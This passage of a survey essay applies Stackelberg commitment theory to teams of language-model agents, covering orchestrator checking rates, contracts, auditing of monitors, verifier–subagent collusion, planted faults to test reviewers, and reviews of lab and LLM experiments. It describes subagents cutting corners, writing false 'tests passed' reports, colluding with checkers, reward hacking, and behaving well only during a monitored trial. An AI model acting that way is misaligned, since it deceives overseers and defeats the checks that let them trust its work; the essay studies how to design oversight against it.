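| **Follower plays Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bottom is always better for the leader, so in the only Nash equilibrium the follower plays Middle and the leader gets 0. The leader would like the follower to play Left. Neither device achieves this profitably alone:

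- If the leader plays Bottom and pays for Left, it has to pay 2 to match what Middle offers, which uses up its whole gain.
- If it only mixes its actions, Right beats Left for the follower whenever the leader plays Bottom at all.

Suppose the leader instead commits to Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and promises to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three actions then give the follower 2/3, so it is again indifferent. Playing Top sometimes makes Middle less attractive, and the payment offsets the advantage of Right. If the follower picks Left, the leader gets −1 × 1/3 + (2 − 1) × 2/3 = 1/3. Raising the payment to 1.1 makes Left strictly best for the follower and still leaves the leader 0.27.

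Sauerberg and Oesterheld also worked out when a computer can find the best commitment in polynomial time:

| Situation | Definite action and payments | Mixture and payments |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One follower | Fast | Fast |
| Two or more followers, only the leader commits | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Chain of three that commit in turn | Fast | NP-hard |
| Any number of followers, and the leader can send them signals based on its own action | Fast | Fast |

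The problem is simple with one follower whose payoffs the leader knows. To get a particular response to a definite action, the leader pays the follower the difference between what it would earn from its best alternative and what it would earn from that response. The leader then picks the outcome that leaves it the most after payment. With two followers, the problem is hard even if the leader has only one action and chooses only the payments. It is also hard with a single follower whose payoffs are private, which is probably the closest case to a language model. As with commitments without payments, the problem is much easier if the leader instructs each follower than if the followers are left to find an equilibrium.

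Payments aren't always worth making. If the orchestrator in the checking game promises the subagent a bonus of 2 for each piece of work that passes a check, the checking rate needed for proper work falls from 1/4 to 1/5, but the orchestrator's payoff also falls, from 9.5 to 9.2. The threat of getting caught is already enough to make the subagent work properly, and the orchestrator never has to carry out that threat if it does.

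### Contracts that agents learn

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a principal (the party that pays) to offer contracts to learning agents. At each step the principal offers payments for the possible outcomes, then the agent sees the offer and chooses an action. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, and its payments can't be negative.

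In one step of their running example, the agent can either make an effort, which lowers its payoff by 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or do nothing and succeed 10% of the time. Success is worth 14/9 to the principal. If the principal pays b for success, the agent averages 0.9b − 0.8 from effort and 0.1b from doing nothing, so effort becomes worthwhile at b = 1. The principal then averages 0.5, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing.

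For games with many steps, Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal makes its best offer in every situation that could arise. This rules out threatening a bad contract that the principal wouldn't want to offer later. The principal may earn less than a Stackelberg leader, but only its current offer has to bind. The method alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and the principal's best contracts for that policy. If both are found exactly, the method reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds for a game of T steps.

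Ivanov and colleagues tested their method on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and any other coin 0.2, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish learners take them anyway. The principal aimed to maximise the agents' combined reward with small payments. It learned contracts that matched the result of full cooperation while paying just over 30% of that reward. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch under these contracts. The agents followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations, and their combined reward stayed close to the training result. Paying the same share as a flat proportion of the reward worked much less well, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

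These agents were small networks trained on the payments themselves. A language-model subagent has usually finished training when the orchestrator makes its offer, so it is not obvious what could serve as payment. In Garrido-Merchán's dictionary, a transfer becomes an extra term in the reward function, which makes a payment a training reward. An orchestrator could promise one only if the subagent's work later became training data under a scoring rule that the orchestrator controlled. Such a reward also isn't a transfer in the usual sense, since the orchestrator gives nothing up.

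At run time, an orchestrator could offer a larger token budget, more computing capacity or further tasks, but these count as payments only if they affect the subagent's choices. If different companies run the two agents, one can pay the other real money, which gives the seller a reason to pick or train a model that earns it. This seems the most natural use of contracts between agents. Any payment should depend on something the subagent can't fake, because paying for a report that all tests passed rewards the subagent for writing that report even if some tests failed.

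### Checking the checker

In a tree, the agent that should check the work is often a middle agent, and it may skip the check for the same reasons a leader might. A contract can give it a reason to check. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal that can't commit to auditing, so the contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. The principal audits more often than it would with commitment. In the checking game, the rate is 1/4 with or without commitment, but only because the payoffs are fixed.

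A harsher penalty for corner-cutting didn't help an orchestrator that couldn't commit to a checking rate, but a binding fine that goes to the orchestrator helps. Suppose the subagent has to transfer 4 to the orchestrator when it is caught. Checking bad work then gives the orchestrator 8, so checks are worthwhile at a lower rate of bad work. The subagent cuts corners on a fifth of tasks instead of a third, the checking rate falls to 1/6, and the orchestrator gets 8 instead of 6.67. However, the orchestrator now gains from finding faults, so the evidence has to be something it can't invent.

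The leader can also hand the decision to an agent with different payoffs. In Mookherjee (1989), *Delegation as Commitment*, a government can't commit to auditing tax returns, but it does as well as if it could when it delegates the decision to a manager with a simple incentive scheme. The scheme uses only public totals, and committing directly to those totals would not have worked as well. A separate verifier for which checking is no burden could do the same for an orchestrator, as long as the orchestrator can't overrule it.

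The verifier and the subagent may collude, though. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but not forge it, and the agent can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. To prevent this, the principal must pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting the evidence as the agent would pay for silence. In the checking game a caught subagent loses 8, so a reward of 8 would be enough. The top agent never has to pay it if the subagent always works properly. But a middle agent that also writes the subagent's instructions could earn the reward by asking for bad work and then reporting it.

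Collusion does more damage when nobody can commit to auditing. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor who is fairly easy to compromise can be completely useless, even when penalties for fraud are very stiff. They conclude that independent external auditors are needed. Two copies of one model have little to bribe each other with, but they may overlook the same faults, and an outside checker would help with that too.

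None of this ensures that the middle agent looks at the work. If the subagent always works properly, the middle agent can report "no fault" without looking and always be right. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) solves this with a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when its observations are private and take effort to make. The top of the hierarchy occasionally arranges a fault in secret and pays the monitor according to whether its report matches what was arranged.

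Suppose that skipping a check saves the middle agent 2, and that a share s of the tasks due for a check contain a planted fault. Missing one has to lower the middle agent's payoff by at least 2/s:

- If one task in five has a planted fault, a loss of 10 is enough.
- If only one in twenty does, the loss has to be 40.

False alarms need a penalty as well, or the middle agent could report a fault every time. As planted faults become rarer, the subagent's work gets closer to always being proper, but the stakes for the middle agent rise without limit. Rahman calls an outcome virtually enforceable if contracts can approach it but may never quite reach it.

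With software, the top agent can test the reviewer without asking anyone for bad work. It can insert a known bug into a copy of the finished code, send the copy to the reviewer and use the original. The bug has to resemble real ones, because a reviewer that recognises planted bugs can report those and ignore the rest.

### When subordinates can bind themselves too

Followers may also be able to use these devices. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that everyone can read and that even its creator can't change after deploying it, so one agent's contract can respond to other agents' contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, show how powerful this is with an example of vendors selling popsicles along a one-way boardwalk.

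A popsicle is worth 1 to the buyer, whose payoff shrinks by a factor d with each step to the next vendor. Suppose that d = 0.9. Without contracts, vendor 2 offers popsicles for nothing, so vendor 1 can charge only 0.1 and the buyer gets 0.9. Now vendor 1 deploys a contract with these rules:

- If any other vendor commits to a price below 1, vendor 1 charges 0.
- If all the others charge 1 and the buyer commits to buying from vendor 1 with a side payment of 1, vendor 1 charges 0 on top of that payment.
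- Otherwise, vendor 1 charges 1.

A vendor that undercuts sells nothing, because vendor 1 is closer and now charges nothing. The other vendors may as well charge 1, and the buyer may as well make the side payment. Vendor 1 gets 1 and everyone else gets nothing. They are indifferent about complying, but vendor 1 could give up a small part of its profit to persuade them. Landis and Schwartzbach think current blockchains can't run this attack.

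The agent whose commitment can depend on the others' commitments has the advantage, regardless of the order in which they commit. Vendor 1 commits first here, and it wins because its contract depends on all the later ones.

In the checking game, the orchestrator's payoff depends heavily on which agent can make its commitment conditional on the other's. If the orchestrator can, it commits to never checking a subagent that has committed to proper work, and to always checking any other. The subagent then commits to proper work, and the orchestrator gets 10. If the subagent has this ability instead, it can commit to cutting corners on nearly 60% of tasks if the orchestrator commits to never checking, and on all tasks otherwise. The orchestrator then commits to never checking, because that gives it slightly more than 4 and any other commitment gives it at most 4.

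| Who can bind itself | Orchestrator's payoff | Subagent's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Neither | 6.67 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, to a checking rate | 9.5 | 3 |
| Both, and the orchestrator's rule responds to the subagent's | 10 | 3 |
| Both, and the subagent's rule responds to the orchestrator's | 4 | 4.2 |

If both rules can respond to each other, neither side needs to lead. In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other's text before it acts. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect if it isn't. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one. The same method can support many other outcomes. In the checking game, these range from 10 for the orchestrator and 3 for the subagent to 4 for the orchestrator and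 4.2 for the subagent, so mutual binding doesn't determine who benefits. The method is also fragile, since one extra space makes two programs different, and the text of a prompt doesn't determine what a language model will do.

The designer of a tree of agents therefore has a good reason to control which agents get commitment devices and what the devices' rules can depend on. It is useful for a middle agent to be able to commit to checking its own subagents, but dangerous if it can also commit to doing bad work unless the top agent stops checking.

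### Keeping the ability to correct mistakes

A binding commitment holds the leader to a rule even when the rule is flawed. Garrido-Merchán interprets reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as a follower's best response to a badly written commitment. In this interpretation, the designers lead by choosing the reward, and the model responds like a contractor exploiting a loophole.

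Suppose a person has bound the orchestrator to a checking rate of 0.30, but undetected corner-cutting turns out to be worth 6 to the subagent instead of the estimated 5. The subagent then always cuts corners, and the orchestrator gets 1.2 per task, compared with 6.67 without any commitment. A permanent commitment to 0.30 gains the orchestrator 2.73 per task if the true value is 5 and loses it 5.47 if the value is 6, so it is worth making only if the chance that the value is 6 is below one third.

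The commitment doesn't have to be permanent. A subagent that does only one task must be able to rely on the rule only until its work has been judged. If a person reviews the rate after every 100 tasks, and changes apply only to tasks that haven't started, each subagent faces a binding rule. In the bad case, all 30 checks in the first block find poor work, and the person raises the rate to 0.40. The average over 1,000 tasks is then 8.4, still well above 6.67. Similarly, a company that commits by freezing an orchestrator's weights can retrain it between jobs without weakening its commitments, as long as the version doesn't change during a job.

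A minimum rate is enough to make the orchestrator keep its commitment, so the software can leave it free to check more. If fewer checks would be better, the orchestrator could ask a person to approve them. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* supports this arrangement. It considers a well-informed agent that is biased towards higher actions, and finds that if the cost of an audit is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any action up to the threshold, or request an audit and get the action that the facts justify. For an orchestrator, the "action" would be the share of tasks it leaves unchecked.

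Reviews help only if the leader can learn the right policy from the results. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) studies a leader that faces a series of followers of different types and tries to predict each one's type from its context. In the worst case the leader never stops making mistakes that lower its payoff, but it can learn if the link between context and type is simple enough. The followers in this model always give their best response to the current policy. A follower that looks ahead may not. For example, a long-lived subagent could work properly throughout a trial of a 10% checking rate, then start cutting corners once the person has made that rate permanent. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites proofs that a leader can't in general approximate its Stackelberg payoff against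 strategic or noisy learners.

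## Language-model teams built as leader-follower games

Several research groups have built or designed teams of language models as Stackelberg games, and most report gains over their baselines. These gains may come from commitment, but they may also come from a leader dividing the work better, picking more useful training examples or throwing out bad results. Commitment can explain a gain only if the followers' behaviour depends on the leader's policy and the leader would want to abandon that policy once the followers had responded. Both conditions hold in the checking game, where the subagent works properly because of the orchestrator's checking rate and the orchestrator would then prefer not to check.

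### A leader that picks the training questions

In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a pool of four to nine language models by having them compete. In each duel the leader draws a question, two models answer it, and the rest of the pool grades both answers from 1 to 10. Grades from models with a better record count for more. After 64 duels all the models train on the results, and the cycle runs eight times. The training uses either DPO, in which the models learn to prefer winning answers to losing ones, or GRPO, in which each model writes four answers to a question and learns from the other models' grades.

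The leader is a simple learning algorithm called EXP3. It keeps a weight for each question and draws questions in proportion to these weights, except that it spreads a fifth of the probability evenly so that no question drops out. After each cycle, it raises the weights of questions that led to informative duels. A duel is most informative when the answers are decent but could be better and the gap between their grades is close to a target. This target shrinks from 60% of the grading scale to 15%, so the leader tends to pick questions that produce clear wins early on and close contests later.

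The main comparison is with Sparta Alignment, an earlier method that draws questions evenly and trains with DPO. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Method | Nine specialised models | Eight research models | Four general models |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Even draws, DPO (Sparta) | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| Adaptive leader, DPO | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.576 |
| Adaptive leader, GRPO | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.609 |

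The paper's headline gain of 7.4% compares the last row with the first, so it reflects a change of training method as well as a change of leader. With DPO in both cases, the adaptive leader changes the scores by +0.024, +0.007 and −0.003. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the leader's effect, because the new method also pairs the models differently for duels. On one mathematics benchmark, four pairing rules gave scores from 0.861 to 0.878, although three of them ran for only two cycles.

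Sparta's leader is the more committed of the two because it never changes its policy. At most, the DPO comparison suggests that a leader benefits from revising its policy as the models improve.

Hahn and colleagues say their system approximates a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the condition they give is for a Nash equilibrium. The leader's reward covers only the duel, so the leader doesn't calculate how training on a question will change the models. Both sides also update once per cycle, and in Garrido-Merchán's account of training, neither side leads if they learn at the same speed. The models never need to know the leader's probabilities either, and would learn just as much if the leader announced one set and used another.

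In a pilot experiment, Google's model Gemini took over as leader. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pool then scored 26.3%, compared with 36.4% under EXP3 and 31.3% under Sparta's even draws. The pool also did worse under Gemini than under even draws on the pilot's other three benchmarks. Gemini and EXP3 both move first, so the difference between them comes from how well each leader chooses, not from the order of moves.

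The subject of the training questions may matter even more. The best model from a pool trained only on mathematics scored 96.3% on a programming benchmark, compared with 63.2% for the best model from a pool trained on that benchmark's own questions. The gap is surprisingly large for models of this size, so the result needs replication. If it holds, the leader made the less important decision, because in these runs it chose only among questions of one type.

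### An orchestrator that splits the task

In Chen and colleagues' system, an orchestrator leads workers that each pursue only their own subtask's payoff. The models' weights are frozen, and they adapt by writing notes into a shared memory. The division of the task stays fixed while the workers revise their parts, and the orchestrator updates its own notes on strategy more slowly.

The theory requires the links between subtasks to be weak. With κ as the largest effect of any link and d as the largest number of links per worker, a worker's gain and the system's differ by at most 2dκ, as before. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

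1. A worker revises its part only if doing so raises its own payoff by more than 2dκ, so the value of the whole output rises too.
2. There are finitely many possible outputs, so the revisions eventually stop.
3. At that point each of the N workers is at most 2dκ below its best payoff, and the links, of which there are at most Nd/2, take away at most κ each.

The output is therefore worth at least the sum of the best possible subtask payoffs minus 2.5Ndκ. If each subtask is worth at most 1 and κ is 0.1, two workers with one link between them are guaranteed to produce at least 1.5 out of a possible 2, but ten workers with three links each are guaranteed only 2.5 out of 10. The orchestrator should look for a division with valuable subtasks and few strong links, but the main experiments don't vary link strength, so they don't test this advice.

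In this model, the orchestrator has no incentive to go back on its division of the work, because once the workers have finished, the value of the output no longer depends on the instructions that led to it. So although the division matters a great deal, the orchestrator doesn't need to be bound to it.

Chen and colleagues tested the full system on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench, with two workers and up to three rounds of coordination. A "gate" admitted a note to the shared memory only if the note improved the result of a test in the actual environment.

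| System | Language model | Repairs solved |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One worker | DeepSeek | 341 (68.2%) |
| Team with gate | DeepSeek | 357 (71.4%) |
| One worker (public leaderboard) | Kimi K2.5 | 354 (70.8%) |
| Team without gate | Kimi K2.5 | 292 (58.4%) |
| Team with gate | Kimi K2.5 | 361 (72.2%) |

The two Kimi teams had the same structure, and the gate accounts for a difference of 69 repairs. Without the gate, the team did much worse than the single worker on the leaderboard, though that worker ran under separate conditions. An orchestrator that moves first was not enough. The DeepSeek runs had matching budgets, but they don't show which part of the system helped, because the single worker had no orchestrator, shared memory or gate.

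The gate resembles a binding commitment to check everything, since the software enforces it. But in the checking game, most of the value of a commitment comes from deterring bad work, whereas the gate seems to work by filtering it out. In one test, the gate let through 6.2% of harmful notes, compared with 34.5% for a gate that judged notes by their text alone. These figures only measure filtering, and testing for deterrence would require counting how many harmful notes the workers propose with and without the gate.

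A proof in the paper shows why reading a note's text isn't enough to judge it. Suppose the system's error is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A helpful note halves the error to 0.2, and a harmful one moves it halfway to 1, to 0.7. Suppose also that the same notes appear in two environments, but the notes that help in one do harm in the other. A judge that sees only the text accepts the same notes in both. If it accepts one note, the error becomes 0.2 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.45, which is worse than the original 0.4. No text-only judge, however capable, can reduce the error in both environments, but a gate that runs a test can. An orchestrator that relies on a subagent's summary has the same limitation unless the summary proves its own claims.

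The gate also has to update the scores it compares new notes with. In a game where the best option changed halfway through, a gate that re-tested its old notes switched to the new option in 2.5 rounds on average. A gate that kept using outdated scores took 7.8 rounds and lost three times as much reward after the change.

### A controller that sets a target and a subsidy

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes the design that gives followers the most room to respond strategically. The leader, a controller, sets a quality target and a subsidy for each turn of a conversation. The follower, an executor, then chooses how much of the conversation to keep in context, how detailed a prompt to write and how many tools to allow. The executor's payoff rises with quality, falls with the token cost left after the subsidy, and falls further if quality misses the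 target.

A small example shows how the two signals work together. Suppose a brief answer has quality 0.8 and cost 0.3, a thorough one has quality 0.9 and cost 0.5, and all three parts of the payoff have equal weight. Without signals, the executor prefers the brief answer, which has a payoff of 0.5 against 0.4. A subsidy alone must cover more than half the cost before the executor prefers the thorough answer. If the controller also sets a quality target of 0.9, any positive subsidy is enough, because the brief answer loses 0.1 for missing the target.

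Wang wants the signals to be steady so that the executor can interpret them. The controller may hold them fixed for several steps, and the design limits how far the subsidy can move in one turn. Suppose the subsidy is 0.5, the controller now wants zero, and the smoothing rule gives the old value a weight of 0.8. Smoothing alone would lower the subsidy to 0.4, but a limit of 0.05 per turn would keep it at 0.45. The paper proves that small changes in the signals cause only small changes in the executor's response if the executor's payoff is smooth and has a single well-defined peak, but it doesn't verify this for the actual executor. It also doesn't compare signals held for different lengths of time.

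This is a weak form of commitment in any case, because the subsidy only changes the cost the executor is supposed to perceive and doesn't lower the controller's payoff. Wang's controller therefore gains nothing by withdrawing a subsidy once the executor has acted on it. In the payments that Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied, by contrast, the leader gives up what the follower receives, so it has a reason to withhold the payment afterwards.

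The executor in the experiments wasn't maximising this payoff either. Wang trained a response model to imitate heuristic preferences, froze it, and trained the controller against it. Quality scores from the simulator used to train the controller had a correlation of only 0.028 with scores from real language models. The recommended settings crossed at least one safety threshold in 79.7% of cases, so Wang then forced all settings into a range chosen from tests on real models.

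The main experiment covered 300 turns, split evenly among five policies. One repaired controller used 581.1 tokens per turn, 17.4% fewer than a cautious fixed policy (703.8). Its quality score was 0.894, compared with 0.899 for the fixed policy, a difference indistinguishable from chance in this experiment. A second repaired controller scored 0.904 but used 817.2 tokens per turn, more than the fixed policy, so the savings depend on the controller.

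The experiment can't separate the effect of the controller's signals from that of the forced range. Doing so would require testing another policy with the same range but a constant signal. If that policy saved as many tokens, the savings would be due to better limits on the executor rather than to leadership. Wang acknowledges the other gaps and calls the result a promising operating point, without claiming that the real system has reached an equilibrium.

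### A planner and a solver with one goal

In *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes a plan for a mathematics problem and another follows it. The solver's reward depends mainly on whether its answer is correct, and the planner's reward is the solver's average correctness. Each also loses points for formatting errors, so their rewards differ slightly, but their goals are essentially the same. The two models train in turn, with one frozen while the other learns.

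One of the baselines here is a single model trained to plan and then solve, so the comparison does isolate the effect of dividing the labour. The table gives average percentages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No further training | 20.05 | 35.89 | 50.24 |
| One model, trained to solve | 25.45 | 33.32 | 50.48 |
| One model, trained to plan and then solve | 25.58 | 35.55 | 50.84 |
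| Separate planner and solver | 26.73 | 36.97 | 53.09 |

Splitting the roles adds between 1.2 and 2.3 points over planning alone. Most of Qwen's gain comes from three extra correct answers on a competition set with only 30 problems. On a different task, judging which of two responses is better, the split raised Llama 3.1's score by 1.3 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.2. The gains are modest, and they can't come from commitment, because the two roles have nearly identical rewards and the planner therefore has no reason to promise one plan and deliver another.

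Another test had the two agents exchange several messages, and compared training them in turn with training them simultaneously. Simultaneous training was noticeably faster, though both versions eventually solved nearly all of the 133 training problems. The simultaneous version also used one shared set of weights, which may explain the difference in speed. Still, the test showed no advantage to training in turn, which more closely resembles leading and following.

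Wan and colleagues also argue that if the pair is to play a Stackelberg game, the solver should lead. If the planner led and committed to assigning only addition and subtraction, the solver would learn to do nothing else. If the solver leads, the planner treats the solver's abilities as fixed and looks for subtasks it can do. This fits the earlier point that the most useful commitment needn't come from the agent giving the instructions. The argument is theoretical, and the experiments didn't train the models this way.

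Roles can also shift during training. When the planner was rewarded for getting the solver to answer consistently, it began to write out full solutions, often including the final answer. The solver turned to checking them, and one stock phrase about verifying the solution became 30 times as common. The assigned leader and follower roles may therefore be a poor guide to what a trained team does.

*How to Train a Leader* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) goes further in this direction. Its "leader" moves last in each round, which makes it closer to a follower in game-theoretic terms. Three frozen models answer a question, and the leader reads their answers and writes its own. The others can revise their answers after seeing the leader's, and the leader then answers again. Training rewards the leader for correct, properly formatted answers.

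The trained leader, when it worked alone, also beat models with standard single-model training. That part of the gain can't come from commitment, because there were no followers to commit to. A simpler explanation is that training with several candidate answers as input improved the leader's reasoning.

### When the leader has to guess

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) offers a theory for cases where the leader has only a conjecture about how the follower will respond. Each agent chooses a prompt for its own language model. The leader's model produces a message, and the follower reads it and picks the prompt with the highest payoff for itself. At equilibrium, the leader's prompt is the best one given its conjecture, and no other conjecture in the leader's set of possible conjectures fits the follower's real behaviour more closely.

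The leader's conjecture has to fit only the responses to messages it sends, so a wrong conjecture can survive. Suppose an orchestrator believes subagents cut corners whatever checking rate it announces. It never announces 0.30, so it never sees that they would have worked properly at that rate. In Zhu's model, the follower sees the finished message but not the probabilities behind it. The leader therefore gains nothing from mixing several messages instead of always sending its best one, whereas in the checking game it can gain from a hidden random draw. The paper's worked example is an email scam that succeeds about a quarter of the time, but Zhu assumed the numbers behind that rate to illustrate the theory.

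A leader can also limit how much harm selfish choices do. *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild* (Wang, Shen and colleagues) treats a group of models as a network with congestion. Its Stackelberg component restricts the network to parallel paths, which keeps the "price of anarchy", the ratio between the cost when everyone chooses selfishly and the lowest possible cost, within a constant bound. The same bound limits the influence of any one faulty or hostile model. The abstract presents these as guarantees and gives no measured gains. Commitment could matter here because a fixed layout changes which selfish choices are worthwhile. Testing that would require a comparison with a leader that can change the layout after the traffic has adjusted.

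### A test that would isolate commitment

An experiment with the checking game could separate the effect of commitment from that of division of labour. Three groups of subagents would do the same tasks with the same work instructions. Software would check 30% of the work in the first two groups, but only the first group would know the rate. The orchestrator would promise the third group a 30% rate, but the group would know that the orchestrator could skip the checks.

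| Group | How a strategic subagent responds | Orchestrator's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Binding rate, subagents know it | Works properly | 9.4 |
| Binding rate, subagents assume that nobody checks | Cuts corners | 1.2 |
| Promised rate, orchestrator free to skip checks | Cuts corners a third of the time | 6.67 |

A difference between the first two groups would mean that subagents respond to the policy, and a difference between the first and third would show what binding adds. If the subagents ignore the policy, as a frozen model may well do, all three groups would perform equally well. None of the experiments described here includes such a comparison.

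These systems also have only two levels, with no middle agent that follows one leader and leads others, so they can't show whether a second layer of commitments would reduce the top agent's advantage as it does in the compute game. Several leaders revise their choices, but only for new rounds: EXP3 after every cycle, Wang's controller between turns, and the leader in Estornell and colleagues after every round. No leader announces a policy, waits for the followers to rely on it and then does something else, so the experiments don't measure what a leader would gain by breaking a promise or how the followers would respond to its next promise.

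## How people and language models respond to promises that do not bind

In theory, followers should ignore an announcement that the leader would rather break than keep. In laboratory experiments, people often act on such announcements anyway, and many leaders keep their word. Language models seem to give promises less weight, although how often they break them varies greatly between games.

### A leader that can revise its move

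Hämäläinen and Leppänen tested the cheating leader from Hämäläinen's theory on 106 engineering students, who played in fixed pairs for 20 to 24 rounds. Each player picked a quantity from 3 to 15. Apart from small adjustments, each unit was worth 24 minus the total quantity, as in the compute game with two agents. The payoffs came from a 2001 experiment by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann. In some pairs, the leader's first choice was final. In others, it was only an announcement, and the leader chose again after seeing the follower's choice. The follower knew the leader's payoffs in some pairs but not in others.

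In theory, a bound leader gets 72 and its follower 36, and the two payoffs are the other way round if the leader can revise. The slides on the experiment give these averages per round:

| Leader's first choice | Follower knows leader's payoffs | Pairs | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Binding | Yes | 11 | 52.9 | 57.9 |
| Non-binding | Yes | 14 | 58.4 | 55.1 |
| Binding | No | 14 | 52.2 | 45.7 |
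| Non-binding | No | 14 | 64.1 | 59.6 |

In the first two rows, leaders did slightly better when they were not bound. This is weak evidence that non-binding promises serve leaders better than binding ones, because it comes from 25 pairs whose payoffs varied widely, and the slides report no significant difference in the total payoff of leader and follower. Both results differ much more from the theory than from each other. Bound leaders got 52.9, where the theory predicts 72, and leaders who could revise got 58.4, where it predicts 36.

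Much of this came from cooperation. If both players choose 6, each gets 72, and no other outcome gives the pair a higher total. With non-binding announcements and known payoffs, both players chose 6 in 33% of all rounds, compared with 22% under binding moves. In the last round, 8 of 14 pairs (57%) did so with non-binding announcements and 5 of 11 (45%) did so under binding moves.

Only 9% of followers chose the best response to the announcement, as a trusting follower does in the theory. When the leader announced 6, the best response was 9, but 35% of followers also chose 6.

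Leaders kept their word in 96% of the cooperative rounds and 17% of the others, or about 43% of all rounds. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, so it doesn't prove that honesty produces cooperation. If a leader announces 6 and then switches to 9, the switch itself keeps the round from counting as cooperative. Some leaders in the other rounds may also have been reacting to a follower who took too much. The 96% does show that cooperation seldom involved a false announcement.

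Announcements mattered most when followers didn't know the leader's payoffs. In that case, the leader and follower together earned 97.9 under binding moves, the lowest total of the four settings, and 123.7 with announcements, the highest. The abstract of Hämäläinen and Leppänen's published 2017 paper describes the same pattern without figures. Subagents usually don't know the orchestrator's payoffs either, because nobody tells them.

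### Announced and binding contributions

*Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation* (Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues, 2011) compared an announcement with a binding move. In Berlin, 72 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, every member received €10 and either kept it or gave all of it to the group. The average payoffs imply that each euro given returned about 67 cents to every member, so giving €10 cost the giver about €3.33 and earned the other two about €6.67 each.

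One third of the participants chose their contributions simultaneously. In the other groups, the computer picked a new leader at random each round. Some leaders made a binding contribution before the others chose. The rest only announced what they would contribute, and then all three members chose at the same time. The table shows average contributions in euros.

| Rounds | No leader | Leader gives first | Leader announces |
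| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1–6 | 6.11 | 6.53 | 6.53 |
| 7–14 | 2.60 | 5.47 | 7.03 |
| 15–20 | 1.52 | 5.21 | 4.86 |
| All | 3.33 | 5.71 | 6.23 |

Announcements worked about as well as binding contributions, and for a while they worked better, because leaders announced more than they gave and followers responded to the announcements. These leaders announced €8.06 on average but gave only €4.25, while leaders whose contributions were binding gave €5.13. Followers gave €7.21 when leaders made announcements and €6.00 when leaders' contributions were binding.

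Leaders broke their announcements in 63 of 160 rounds (39.4%). In 62 of those rounds, the leader had promised to contribute €10 and kept the money. Leaders promised €10 about 129 times, so they broke nearly half of those promises. They earned an average of €18.21 with non-binding announcements, compared with €16.33 with binding contributions, while followers earned a little over €15 either way.

After a leader broke a promise, group members were less likely to contribute in the next round, even though the computer had chosen the leader again at random. They also contributed more when the leader had a better record. In the last six rounds, announcements no longer had any advantage over binding contributions.

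This result is limited evidence about commitment. The ranking of words above actions is uncertain, because each arrangement had only eight groups and the standard errors treat every decision as independent although group members were reacting to one another. More importantly, a binding contribution should have no value in this game, because a follower who cares only about money does best by giving nothing, whatever the leader gives. A binding checking rate, by contrast, changes which action is best for the subagent. Words can therefore match a binding move in Pogrebna and colleagues' game and still not substitute for one in the checking game.

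### Why people depart from the theory

Some of this behaviour is less irrational than it looks, because the players met repeatedly. In Hämäläinen and Leppänen's experiment, once a pair has settled on 6 each, a leader who can revise could switch to 9 and get 81 instead of 72. If the follower then takes the lead in every later round, the leader gets 36 each time, which is 36 less than before. These later losses outweigh the one-time gain of 9 whenever the discount factor is above 0.2, so even a fairly impatient leader has a reason to keep its word.

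The follower gives up less by cooperating than the theory suggests. Taking the lead would give it 72, the same as cooperating with an honest leader. Cooperating is riskier because the follower gets 54 if the leader cheats. Hämäläinen and Leppänen also ran a version in which players met new partners at random. They saw no cooperative outcomes, and the most common result was the Nash equilibrium.

Repetition alone can't explain the results of Pogrebna and colleagues, because their leaderless groups also stayed together for 20 rounds and still stopped contributing. Perhaps the announcement helped people settle on one of several ways of playing. Contributing can be an equilibrium if the group will punish defection later, but so can contributing nothing. An announcement that would be worthless in a single round can then be self-enforcing, much like an announced file format.

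Fairness also matters. Suppose a bound leader takes 12 units. The follower's best response is to take 6, which earns it 36. If it takes 8 instead, its payoff falls only to 32, while the leader's falls from 72 to 48. Hämäläinen and Leppänen cite earlier experiments in which followers disliked unequal payoffs enough to do this, which would explain why bound leaders did so much worse than predicted.

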